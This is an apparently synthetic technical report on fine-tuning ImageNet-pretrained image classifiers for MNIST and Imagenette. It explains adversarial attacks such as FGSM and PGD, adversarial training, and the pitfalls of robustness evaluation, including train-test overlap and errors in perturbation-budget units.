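# Fine-tuning ImageNet pre-trained networks and the robustness of the resulting classifiers

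## Pre-trained weights, fine-tuning and what robustness means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, chains of numerical operations (layers) whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels example images correctly, which requires a great many examples. People who have only a few thousand labelled pictures therefore usually download a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and continue training it on their own pictures. This second round of training is called fine-tuning. It usually gives higher accuracy and takes less time than training from random weights. It also affects how well the classifier handles altered images, a property that researchers call robustness, though they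 use that word for several different things.

ImageNet follows the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database of English, and by August 2014 it held about 14 million labelled images. Most published ImageNet networks are trained on a subset, ImageNet-1k, which was used for an annual recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The organisers collected images from several search engines, using queries in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and paid online workers to vote on whether each image showed the named object. When they rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, so a network that scores well has to distinguish animals that differ mainly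 in coat and muzzle.

A published checkpoint is a file containing the weights of every layer and, for networks that use batch normalization (a rescaling of internal signals), the averages and variances of those signals from training. It does not include the training images. To use it, one also needs the architecture (the code that defines how the layers connect) and the original image size and pixel scaling. ResNet-18, a small and common architecture, has about 11.7 million weights.

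In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how well features learned on some ImageNet classes work for others. They split the 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one of them. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first layer of such networks responds to edges and blobs of colour on nearly any set of natural images, and the first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell when they froze more layers. In the middle of the network, this was mostly because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other, and the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. Near the top, it was because the features had become specific to the old classes. When they trained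 the copied layers too, the loss disappeared, and the networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained on the second half alone. Control networks with the same training time did not show this gain, so longer training does not explain it.

Pre-trained weights help in ways beyond the reuse of visual features. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the new task's images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. The accuracy advantage of pre-trained weights shrank as the blocks got smaller on photographs and clip art, but not on rough line drawings. The weights sped up training in every case, which Neyshabur and colleagues attribute to low-level statistics of the pixels. Their measurements of the distance between weights bear more directly on robustness. After training on a set of photographs,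 the fine-tuned network was at a distance of about 165 from the pre-trained weights, compared with about 797 for a network trained from random weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights comparatively little, so much of what the checkpoint contained probably survives it.

### Three models and two ways to fine-tune

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) divides the network into two parts. The backbone $f$, with weights $\theta_f$, turns an image $x$ into a list of features. The final layer $g$, with weights $\theta_g$, turns those features into class scores, so the prediction is $g(f(x))$. In ResNet-18, the backbone outputs 512 features and the final layer has 1,000 outputs. Adapting the network to a ten-class task means replacing the final layer with a randomly initialized one that has ten outputs and 5,130 parameters.

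Three models recur in the literature. The pre-trained network is the published checkpoint. The fine-tuned model starts from those weights and trains further on the target dataset. The from-scratch model, which Zhang and colleagues call the "standard model", has the same architecture but starts from random weights and trains only on the target dataset. Researchers judge how pre-training affects a classifier by comparing the fine-tuned model with the from-scratch model, since both perform the same task.

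Linear probing, which some papers call partial fine-tuning, trains only the new final layer and leaves the backbone frozen. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, usually with a smaller learning rate (step size) for the backbone than for the new layer. Linear probing takes little compute and carries little risk of overfitting a small dataset, but Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* that it is often less accurate than full fine-tuning.

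This report uses two target datasets as running examples. One is MNIST, which consists of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels. The pixels are nearly binary (ink or no ink), so people can still read the digits after quite large changes in grey level.

Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, including tench (a fish), French horn and English springer. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai prepared it because experiments on all of ImageNet take so long. Ultralytics lists 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images. All of them come from ImageNet, which complicates any test of a network pre-trained on it.

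### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by calculation, so that the model errs. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and let $y$ be the true label. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

and succeeds if $g(f(x+\delta)) \neq y$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change in some norm. With $p=\infty$, the usual choice, no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$; with $p=2$ the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. A budget means little without its units. A change of 0.3 is large where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and less than one grey level where they run from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly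 before an attack, and robust accuracy the share after it.

The simplest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

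As an example, a classifier with two input features computes the score $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and answers "+1" when the score is positive. The input $(0.5,\ 0.6)$ has true label +1 and score $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$, so the classifier is right. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-y\cdot\text{score}})$, is 0.55, and its gradient with respect to the input is about $(-1.28,\ 0.85)$. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers the first feature and raises the second, each by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the input becomes $(0.4,\ 0.7)$, the score becomes $1.2 - 1.4 = -0.2$, and the loss rises to 0.80, so the classifier is now wrong. The score fell by $0.1 \times (3+2) = 0.5$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so any $\varepsilon$ above 0.06 would have flipped the answer.

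Images are easy to attack because they have many pixels. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and average absolute weight $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% after an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly over short distances.

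Almost, but not exactly, and so one step may miss the worst point within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result back into the budget (the operation $\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

In the two-feature example with $\alpha = 0.04$, the first step gives a score of 0.10 and the second gives −0.10. The third step would exceed the budget, so clipping brings the input back to $(0.4,\ 0.7)$. PGD is no stronger than FGSM on a linear model, but it generally is on a deep network.

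Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a training method by putting the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training repeats the same steps for each batch of images. It runs PGD on each image against the current weights, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and updates the weights to lower that loss. Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps on MNIST, so each update needed about 40 additional gradient computations.

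Their ordinary MNIST network reached 99.2% clean accuracy, which FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ reduced to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Measured robust accuracy thus depends on the strength of the attack, which is why later work adds stricter tests such as AutoAttack. The method did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for ordinary training, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no resistance to PGD, and very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image.

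### What else goes by the name of robustness

Robustness in the sense just described concerns deliberate, worst-case changes. The word can also refer to changes that nobody designed to fool the model, such as blur, sensor noise, a different camera, or a sketch in place of a photograph. Researchers call these corruptions or, more broadly, distribution shift. A model that withstands one kind of change may not withstand the other. Consider a linear model whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If each of $n$ pixels moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score shifts by roughly $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. If an attacker chooses the directions so that all the effects add up, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which is about 28 times as much for an MNIST image of 784 pixels.

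In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel left the error at 86.2%, whereas adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. Fine-tuning can also affect adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift differently. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), performance under distribution shift closely followed ordinary accuracy, while adversarial robustness rose early in training, peaked and then declined.

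Robustness to wrong training labels is how much accuracy a classifier keeps when some of its training examples are mislabeled. The test images may still be clean. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review of conflicts between design goals, concludes that this kind of robustness tends to go together with accuracy. It also concludes that adversarial robustness likely comes with higher accuracy on small training sets and likely with lower accuracy on large ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed both effects in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few samples, most visibly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were more.

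Tampering with the checkpoint is a separate problem. Whoever publishes weights can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an image contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. Clean and blurred test images don't contain the trigger, so good results on them are not evidence that the model has no backdoor. A small-budget PGD attack may also miss it.

### Robust and non-robust features

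Most explanations of why fine-tuned models behave as they do under attack go back to a distinction between two sorts of pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $\varphi$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

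$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps classify clean images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only predictive power, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

Tsipras and colleagues built a toy problem in which one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ other features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and means of $\pm 0.03$, each of these weak features barely predicts the label, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.06 can reverse all the means, which reduces the average's accuracy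 to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of 99% or more on this task has robust accuracy of at most 19%. The proof covers their toy distribution, not photographs, and Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier does exist, although ordinary training does not find it.

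The evidence for real images comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They chose a wrong class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new network reached 63.3% when the wrong classes were chosen at random. It still reached 43.7% when all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that is useful for classifying ordinary images. This would also explain why an adversarial example computed on one network often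 fools another, because both have learned similar non-robust features from similar data.

Researchers dispute how much this account explains. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust patterns should be called "features", because patterns as useful as natural ones should also be enough for learning good general representations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small fragments of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts. Even so, ordinary training picks up predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

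ImageNet training also learns them, and fine-tuning starts from the weights that encode them. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, Zhang and colleagues obtained 60.6% clean accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and 89.8% after full fine-tuning of the ImageNet checkpoint. Under the same ten-step PGD attack, accuracy was 40.2% for the model trained from scratch and 15.7% for the fine-tuned one.

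## Preparing MNIST or Imagenette and judging the gain in accuracy

The weights in a checkpoint suit colour photographs of a certain size, with pixel values on a certain scale. Imagenette photographs mostly match this format, but MNIST digits differ in colour, size and pixel scale. Mistakes in converting the images seldom stop the training and lower accuracy only somewhat, or not at all on an easy dataset, so each step needs its own check.

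### Size, channels and pixel scale

ResNet-18 halves the width and height of its input five times. A 224-pixel image reaches the last stage as a 7-by-7 grid, but a 28-pixel digit is reduced to a single point, which leaves the last filters no spatial layout to use. Enlarging the digits to 224 pixels restores the grid but adds no information, and each pass through the network then takes about 64 times as much computation. Kooverjee, James and van Zyl (2020), in *Inter- and Intra-domain Knowledge Transfer for Related Tasks in Deep Character Recognition*, used 128 pixels and suspected that even this hurt their frozen networks.

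One can also change the network instead of the image. *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* (2024) describes a ResNet for small images whose first layer has 3-by-3 filters with a stride of 1 and no pooling after them. Those networks started from random weights. Making this change to a pre-trained ResNet-18 means discarding its first layer, the most transferable one in the checkpoint, because its 7-by-7 filters no longer fit. Resizing the images also changes what an attacker can do with a given perturbation budget.

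The usual way to feed a grey image to a colour network is to copy its one channel three times. Edge filters then work as before. Filters that respond to a contrast between colours receive three nearly equal values, which mostly cancel, so part of the first layer contributes little on MNIST digits.

The common ResNet checkpoints take pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, then normalized by subtracting the ImageNet means for red, green and blue (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) and dividing by the standard deviations (0.229, 0.224, 0.225). In the red channel, black becomes −2.12 and white becomes 2.25. Using MNIST's own mean and standard deviation instead (about 0.13 and 0.31) turns the black background into −0.42, which is a medium grey on the ImageNet scale. Forgetting to divide by 255 is worse, because white then enters the network at over 1,100.

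Full fine-tuning can adapt to wrongly scaled inputs, so the final accuracy on MNIST may not reveal the error. Linear probing can't adapt this way, so unusually low accuracy from a probe is a warning. With Imagenette, a more direct test is to run the untouched checkpoint, with its original 1,000-class layer, on a few dozen of the photographs. It should classify most of them correctly, and if it doesn't, the scale, the colour order or the crop is wrong.

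According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.imagenette*, Imagenette comes in three sizes: full, 320 pixels and 160 pixels. The 160-pixel images must be enlarged for a 224-pixel network and lack fine detail that the checkpoint learned to use. For testing, the standard recipe scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224, or 87.5%. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared whole images with such crops on validation data, and the crops usually gave higher accuracy. For training, random crops and mirror images add useful variety to photographs, but mirroring is unsuitable for MNIST because a reversed 3 is not a digit.

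### The new layer, learning rates and batch normalization

A randomly initialized layer with ten outputs should start with a loss near $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the loss from giving every class equal probability. A much larger initial loss suggests that the old layer is still in place or that the pixels are scaled incorrectly.

The smaller learning rate for the backbone protects what it has already learned. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a small network pre-trained on 600 images learned a new task from 30. Over eight random seeds, training from scratch averaged 63.6% accuracy, a frozen backbone 69.5%, and fine-tuning with a much smaller backbone learning rate 76.7%. The standard deviation was 6.8 points from scratch and about one point for the other two. Too high a rate overwrites the backbone and moves the result towards that of training from scratch,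 while too low a rate gives a result close to linear probing.

A fair comparison also needs separate hyperparameter searches for fine-tuning and training from scratch. Kornblith and colleagues tried seven learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 for fine-tuning, but had to shift the range to 0.001 to 1.0 for training from scratch, which worked best with higher learning rates and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

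Batch normalization causes the least visible errors. In training mode each such layer rescales its signals by the average and variance of the current batch, and it keeps a running average of both:

$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow m\,\mu_{\text{run}} + (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

In test mode, batch normalization uses the running values, which describe ImageNet photographs when fine-tuning starts. Each training step multiplies the weight of the old values by $m$, so if $m$ is close to 1 and the dataset is small, the running values still describe ImageNet when fine-tuning ends. With batches of 256 images, one pass over Imagenette's 9,469 training images takes 37 steps. After that pass, the old statistics keep 69% of their weight at $m = 0.99$ but only 2% at $m = 0.9$. Kornblith and colleagues set $m = \max(1 - 10/s,\ 0.9)$, where $s$ is the number of steps per pass, which gives 0.9 for Imagenette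 and about 0.96 for MNIST. PyTorch uses the word "momentum" for $1-m$, so $m = 0.9$ corresponds to a PyTorch momentum of 0.1.

The alternative is to freeze the ImageNet statistics. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) note that fine-tuners do this when memory limits them to very small batches, whose own averages are too noisy, and that this option is not available when training from scratch. Linear probing needs particular care because freezing the weights does not freeze the running averages, so a backbone left in training mode keeps changing its features. The symptom is a model that scores well in training mode but badly in test mode, or whose prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

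### When pre-training raises accuracy

Kornblith and colleagues compared linear probing, full fine-tuning and training from scratch for every pairing of 16 architectures with 12 datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 pairings. The gain varied widely, as these results for ResNet-50 show (accuracy in per cent, averaged over classes in the last four rows).

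| Dataset | Training images | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | From scratch | Gain of fine-tuning over scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 75,750 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 2.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 59.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 3.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 6,667 | 58.5 | 86.6 | 79.6 | 7.0 |
| Pets | 3,680 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 | 14.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 3,060 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 65.6 | 26.2 |
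| Flowers | 2,040 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 87.9 | 9.6 |

The gain in accuracy depends on the dataset's size and on how much its classes overlap with ImageNet's. Most of the breeds in Pets are ImageNet classes, and even linear probing reaches 91.5% there. ImageNet contains more car pictures than Stanford Cars, but it has only ten broad car classes, whereas the classes in Stanford Cars specify make, model and year. With Inception v4, the best architecture on Stanford Cars, the gain was only 0.6 points.

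When Kornblith and colleagues trained on smaller subsets of the datasets, pre-training helped substantially on every dataset at the smallest subset sizes, and linear probing matched or beat fine-tuning with 47 to 800 images in total. On Aircraft, training from scratch had caught up at 1,600 images, or 16 per class. However, they chose the settings on a large validation set, which someone with so few labels wouldn't have.

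Fine-tuning sped up training more dependably than it improved accuracy. Fine-tuned networks reached 90% of their best odds of a correct answer after an average of 26 passes over the data, while networks trained from scratch took 444. A short training schedule therefore exaggerates the gain in accuracy from fine-tuning. The from-scratch result on Pets in the table is 78.1%, while Zhang and colleagues obtained 60.6% with ResNet-18. The architectures differ, but a gap that large is a reason to ask how long a from-scratch baseline was trained and who tuned it.

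Kaiming He and colleagues made this point for object detection, where the network must also draw a box around each object. They trained on COCO, a set of 118,000 images of everyday scenes, and scored the results by average precision (0 to 100). After about 24 passes through the data, a ResNet-50 detector that started from ImageNet weights scored 40.3, and one that started from random weights scored 36.8. After about 72 passes, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. With only 10,000 training images, the randomly initialized detector still nearly matched the pre-trained one (25.9 against 26.0), but it needed nearly four times as many steps. With 3,500 images it scored 9.3, against 16.0 for the pre-trained detector. With 1,000 images it scored 5.4, even after its training settings were tuned separately, and the pre-trained detector scored 9.9.

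The threshold of somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images does not apply to classification. A COCO image contains about seven labelled objects. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but only 2.3 objects in each, training from scratch did not match pre-training, scoring 77.6 against 82.7.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees, with exceptions that matter for images other than ordinary photographs. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) found that ImageNet weights raised accuracy on wildlife pictures and shortened training. They even outperformed weights from Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife collection much closer to the test images but smaller and less varied. *A Comparative Study of Custom CNNs, Pre-trained Models, and Transfer Learning* (2026) ranks fine-tuning first on every dataset it covers, but its from-scratch network was a smaller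 custom design, so the pre-trained weights may not explain the whole difference.

The clearest exception comes from microscopy. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026), networks learned to recognise developmental defects from 5% of the available labels, about 168 embryos. Training from scratch gave 45.7%, and ordinary ImageNet weights gave only 27.1%. ImageNet weights from a method that learns without labels gave 58.8%, and the same method applied to embryo images gave 70.2%. These results contradict the idea that ordinary ImageNet weights always help when labels are scarce, but they don't prove that such weights do harm in microscopy generally, because a learning rate that suits one set of starting weights better than another can produce a gap like this.

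*USB Gym* (2026) describes networks that outline structures in grey ultrasound frames copied to three channels, much like prepared MNIST digits. With a ResNet-50 backbone, starting from ImageNet weights gave a null result, changing the final positioning error by −0.58 mm (interval −2.33 to +1.16 mm). The test was too small to show that starting with and without ImageNet weights is equivalent.

The gain from pre-training also depends on the size of the network. *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025) tested classification on picture styles absent from training and found that ImageNet weights helped large and some mid-sized networks, but the benefit shrank and then turned negative as the networks became extremely small. The training schedule still affects the comparison too. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) treats its comparison with a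 from-scratch network as descriptive only, because a fixed training budget favours the pre-trained network.

### MNIST leaves no room for a gain

A network with just two convolutional layers, trained from scratch, reached 99.18% accuracy on MNIST in *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016). A five-nearest-neighbours classifier, which uses no neural network, reached 96.88%. *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms* (2018) shows accuracy levelling off at about a tenth of the training set, or 6,000 digits, so most of the training images add little.

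Differences between MNIST accuracies near 99.5% are hard to tell from chance. On 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error at that level is about 0.14 points. *CvS* (2021) lists 99.62% for a method built on a pre-trained ResNet-101 and 99.45% for a network trained from scratch, both with all the labels. The sampling of test images alone could produce this difference of 38 errors against 55. Equal accuracy on full MNIST is also no evidence that the pre-trained weights left the classifier unchanged, because two models can agree on nearly every clean digit and respond quite differently to an attack.

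With few labels, accuracy is no longer close to 100%, and pre-training appears to help much more. With one labelled digit per class, the pre-trained method scored 71% and the from-scratch network 15.25%. With ten per class, the scores were 92.7% and 37.17%, with fifty they were 97.8% and 96.28%, and with a hundred there was no difference. But the two methods differ in much more than pre-training. The pre-trained method learns to mark which pixels belong to the digit, uses a different architecture and sees images enlarged to 128 pixels. The from-scratch network also trained on mirrored digits, which can only have hurt its accuracy.

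Evidence from frozen backbones suggests the opposite. In *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification*, Ramalho, Sousbie and Peluchetti (2019) fitted simple classifiers to ImageNet features with 1 to 20 labels per class. The features worked well on birds, cars and flowers, but poorly on MNIST and photographed house numbers. Robust checkpoints did better than ordinary ones on such unfamiliar images. Ramalho and colleagues did not update the backbone, so full fine-tuning might still do well.

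Even pre-training on closely related data may make no difference to the final score. Kooverjee and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and fine-tuned it on another collection of handwritten digits. It outperformed the model trained from scratch for the first two passes over the data, then both levelled off at an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.98.

Judging the gain in accuracy requires training the fine-tuned and from-scratch models on small random subsets, with the same architecture, image size and augmentation. *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* offers a usable design, although its networks all start from random weights. It uses 50 networks for each training size, from 10 MNIST images to all 60,000. Each network has its own random draw with the same number of images per class, and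 all are tested on the full 10,000 test images. Giving the fine-tuned and from-scratch models the same draws would separate the effect of the pre-trained weights from random variation between samples.

### Imagenette's test images are mostly ImageNet training images

On Imagenette, well-tuned networks trained from random weights reach about 95% accuracy at 256 pixels after 200 epochs, which leaves a little room for improvement. But a network fine-tuned from an ImageNet checkpoint is tested largely on images that were used, with their labels, to train that checkpoint.

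In December 2019 Howard replaced Imagenette's original split, which had a much smaller validation set, with the present one of roughly 70% training and 30% validation images. The validation set, which most people use as the test set, has 3,925 images, or about 392 per class. ImageNet's official validation set has 50 images per class, or 500 for Imagenette's ten classes. The contest's test images can't have supplied the rest, because the organisers kept their labels private. So at least $3{,}925 - 500 = 3{,}425$ of Imagenette's validation images, or 87%, must come from ImageNet's training set. If the new split was random, only about 147 of the 500 official validation images ended up in Imagenette's validation set, and the share is 96%.

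File names also suggest that Imagenette's validation images come from ImageNet's training set. *Fastai Data block API foundations* (2020) lists the first few file names in the validation folder, such as n02979186_12590.JPEG. ImageNet names its training images this way, with a class code followed by a number, whereas the names of its official validation images begin with ILSVRC2012_val.

It is harder to say how much this overlap inflates accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues searched their datasets for images that also appear in ImageNet's training set. They found 229 among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, and their best fine-tuned network classified 95.6% of these correctly, against 87.5% of the rest. Some of that gap may arise because the duplicated images are easier. The duplicates made up only 2.3% of the test set, so they raised the overall score by just 0.2 points, but Kornblith and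 colleagues still removed them before comparing with networks trained from scratch. In Imagenette, nearly nine in ten test images were used in pre-training, so the reported accuracy includes almost the whole advantage. That advantage must be smaller than eight points, because accuracy on Imagenette is already so high.

The bias probably favours pre-trained networks on robustness too. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so an attacker has to raise it further to cause an error. A robust checkpoint has even been trained on attacked versions of the test images. A claim that a fine-tuned model withstands attacks better than a from-scratch model is therefore doubtful if it rests on Imagenette's standard split. A finding that the fine-tuned model is weaker is harder to dismiss, because it appears despite this advantage. Networks that start from random weights are not affected. Robustness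 studies do use Imagenette, for example *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues, 2022), so the starting weights are the first thing to check.

A clean split takes a few minutes. It pools the two folders, which hold 13,394 images, and reserves every file whose name begins with ILSVRC2012_val as the test set. There should be 500 of these, fifty per class. The other 12,894 images are divided into a training set and a set for choosing settings, with the same division for the fine-tuned and from-scratch models. If a copy of the dataset has renamed files, the test set has to be identified by matching images against the official validation set. The checkpoint's publisher may have used those official images to choose its settings, but no weights were fitted to them.

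Testing on fewer images makes the accuracy estimate less precise. At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points with 500 images, compared with 1.6 with 3,925. Because both models are tested on the same images, some of that precision can be recovered by counting only the images that exactly one model classifies correctly, as in the exact McNemar test that Kornblith and colleagues used. If there are 20 such images and one model is right on 15 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

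Even when the pictures are new, however, the checkpoint has already learned Imagenette's ten classes from well over a thousand labelled examples each. Keeping only the ten relevant outputs of its original final layer would give an Imagenette classifier without further training, and this classifier should be included in the comparison as a baseline.

Pre-training on the target classes can also change which cues a network uses. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained ResNet-18 to separate dogs from cats in a dataset where the animals' colour was misleadingly linked to the label. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animal itself when it started from ImageNet weights, which had already learned to recognise dogs and cats. Someone whose own classes are absent from ImageNet can't count on that help, and a test on Imagenette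 won't show what happens without it. Testing that requires a dataset of unfamiliar classes, such as aircraft models, or a checkpoint trained without Imagenette's ten classes, much as Yosinski and colleagues trained on one half of ImageNet and tested on the other.

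## Measuring adversarial robustness correctly

A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Most mistakes in a test therefore make a model look more robust than it is, though a few make it look less robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences against adversarial examples. Much of the checklist also applies to undefended fine-tuned classifiers.

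### The norm, the budget and its units

The checklist starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the usual threat model for an image classifier, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows all the weights, and may change the image by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm.

Papers do not always make the unit of $\varepsilon$ clear. Mądry and colleagues give their budgets as 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10 in the same sentence. The first number is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the second is in grey levels from 0 to 255, so the CIFAR-10 budget is about a tenth of the MNIST one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) avoids the ambiguity by writing 16/255 and adding that this equals 16 grey levels.

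Zhang and colleagues give no unit for their budgets of 0.5 and 2.0. If pixels are on the 0-to-1 scale, 2.0 would exceed the range. Even 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same solid grey, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and then no classifier could do better than guessing. Since the from-scratch model on Pets kept 40.2% accuracy at 0.5, the unit is most likely one grey level.

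### Attack the image before preprocessing

The attack should change the pixels of the original image, and its gradient should pass through every later step: resizing, copying the grey channel and normalization. The simplest way to do this is to put these steps and the network into one function that takes pixel values from 0 to 1. Resizing in an ordinary image library blocks the gradient, so the function needs a differentiable version of the same operation.

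Many data loaders deliver images that are already normalized, and it is tempting to attack those directly. Because normalization divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, a change $\delta_u$ in the normalized value corresponds to a pixel change of $\delta_x = \sigma\,\delta_u$. With $\sigma \approx 0.225$, a budget of 8/255 applied after normalization allows a pixel change of only

$$0.225 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx \frac{1.8}{255}.$$

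If an attack applies a pixel-space budget such as 8/255 directly to normalized values, the attacker gets less than a quarter of the stated budget and the model looks more robust than it is. When an attack has to use normalized values, dividing the budget by each channel's $\sigma$ corrects the error, so 8/255 becomes about 0.139.

Clipping can cause the opposite error. Attack code usually clips its result to the range from 0 to 1 because it is written for pixel values. In the normalized red channel, 0 stands for a pixel value of 0.485 and 1 for 0.714, so clipping raises all darker values to 0.485 and lowers all brighter ones to 0.714. Accuracy may then collapse even with $\varepsilon = 0$, and the evaluator may wrongly attribute the drop to the attack.

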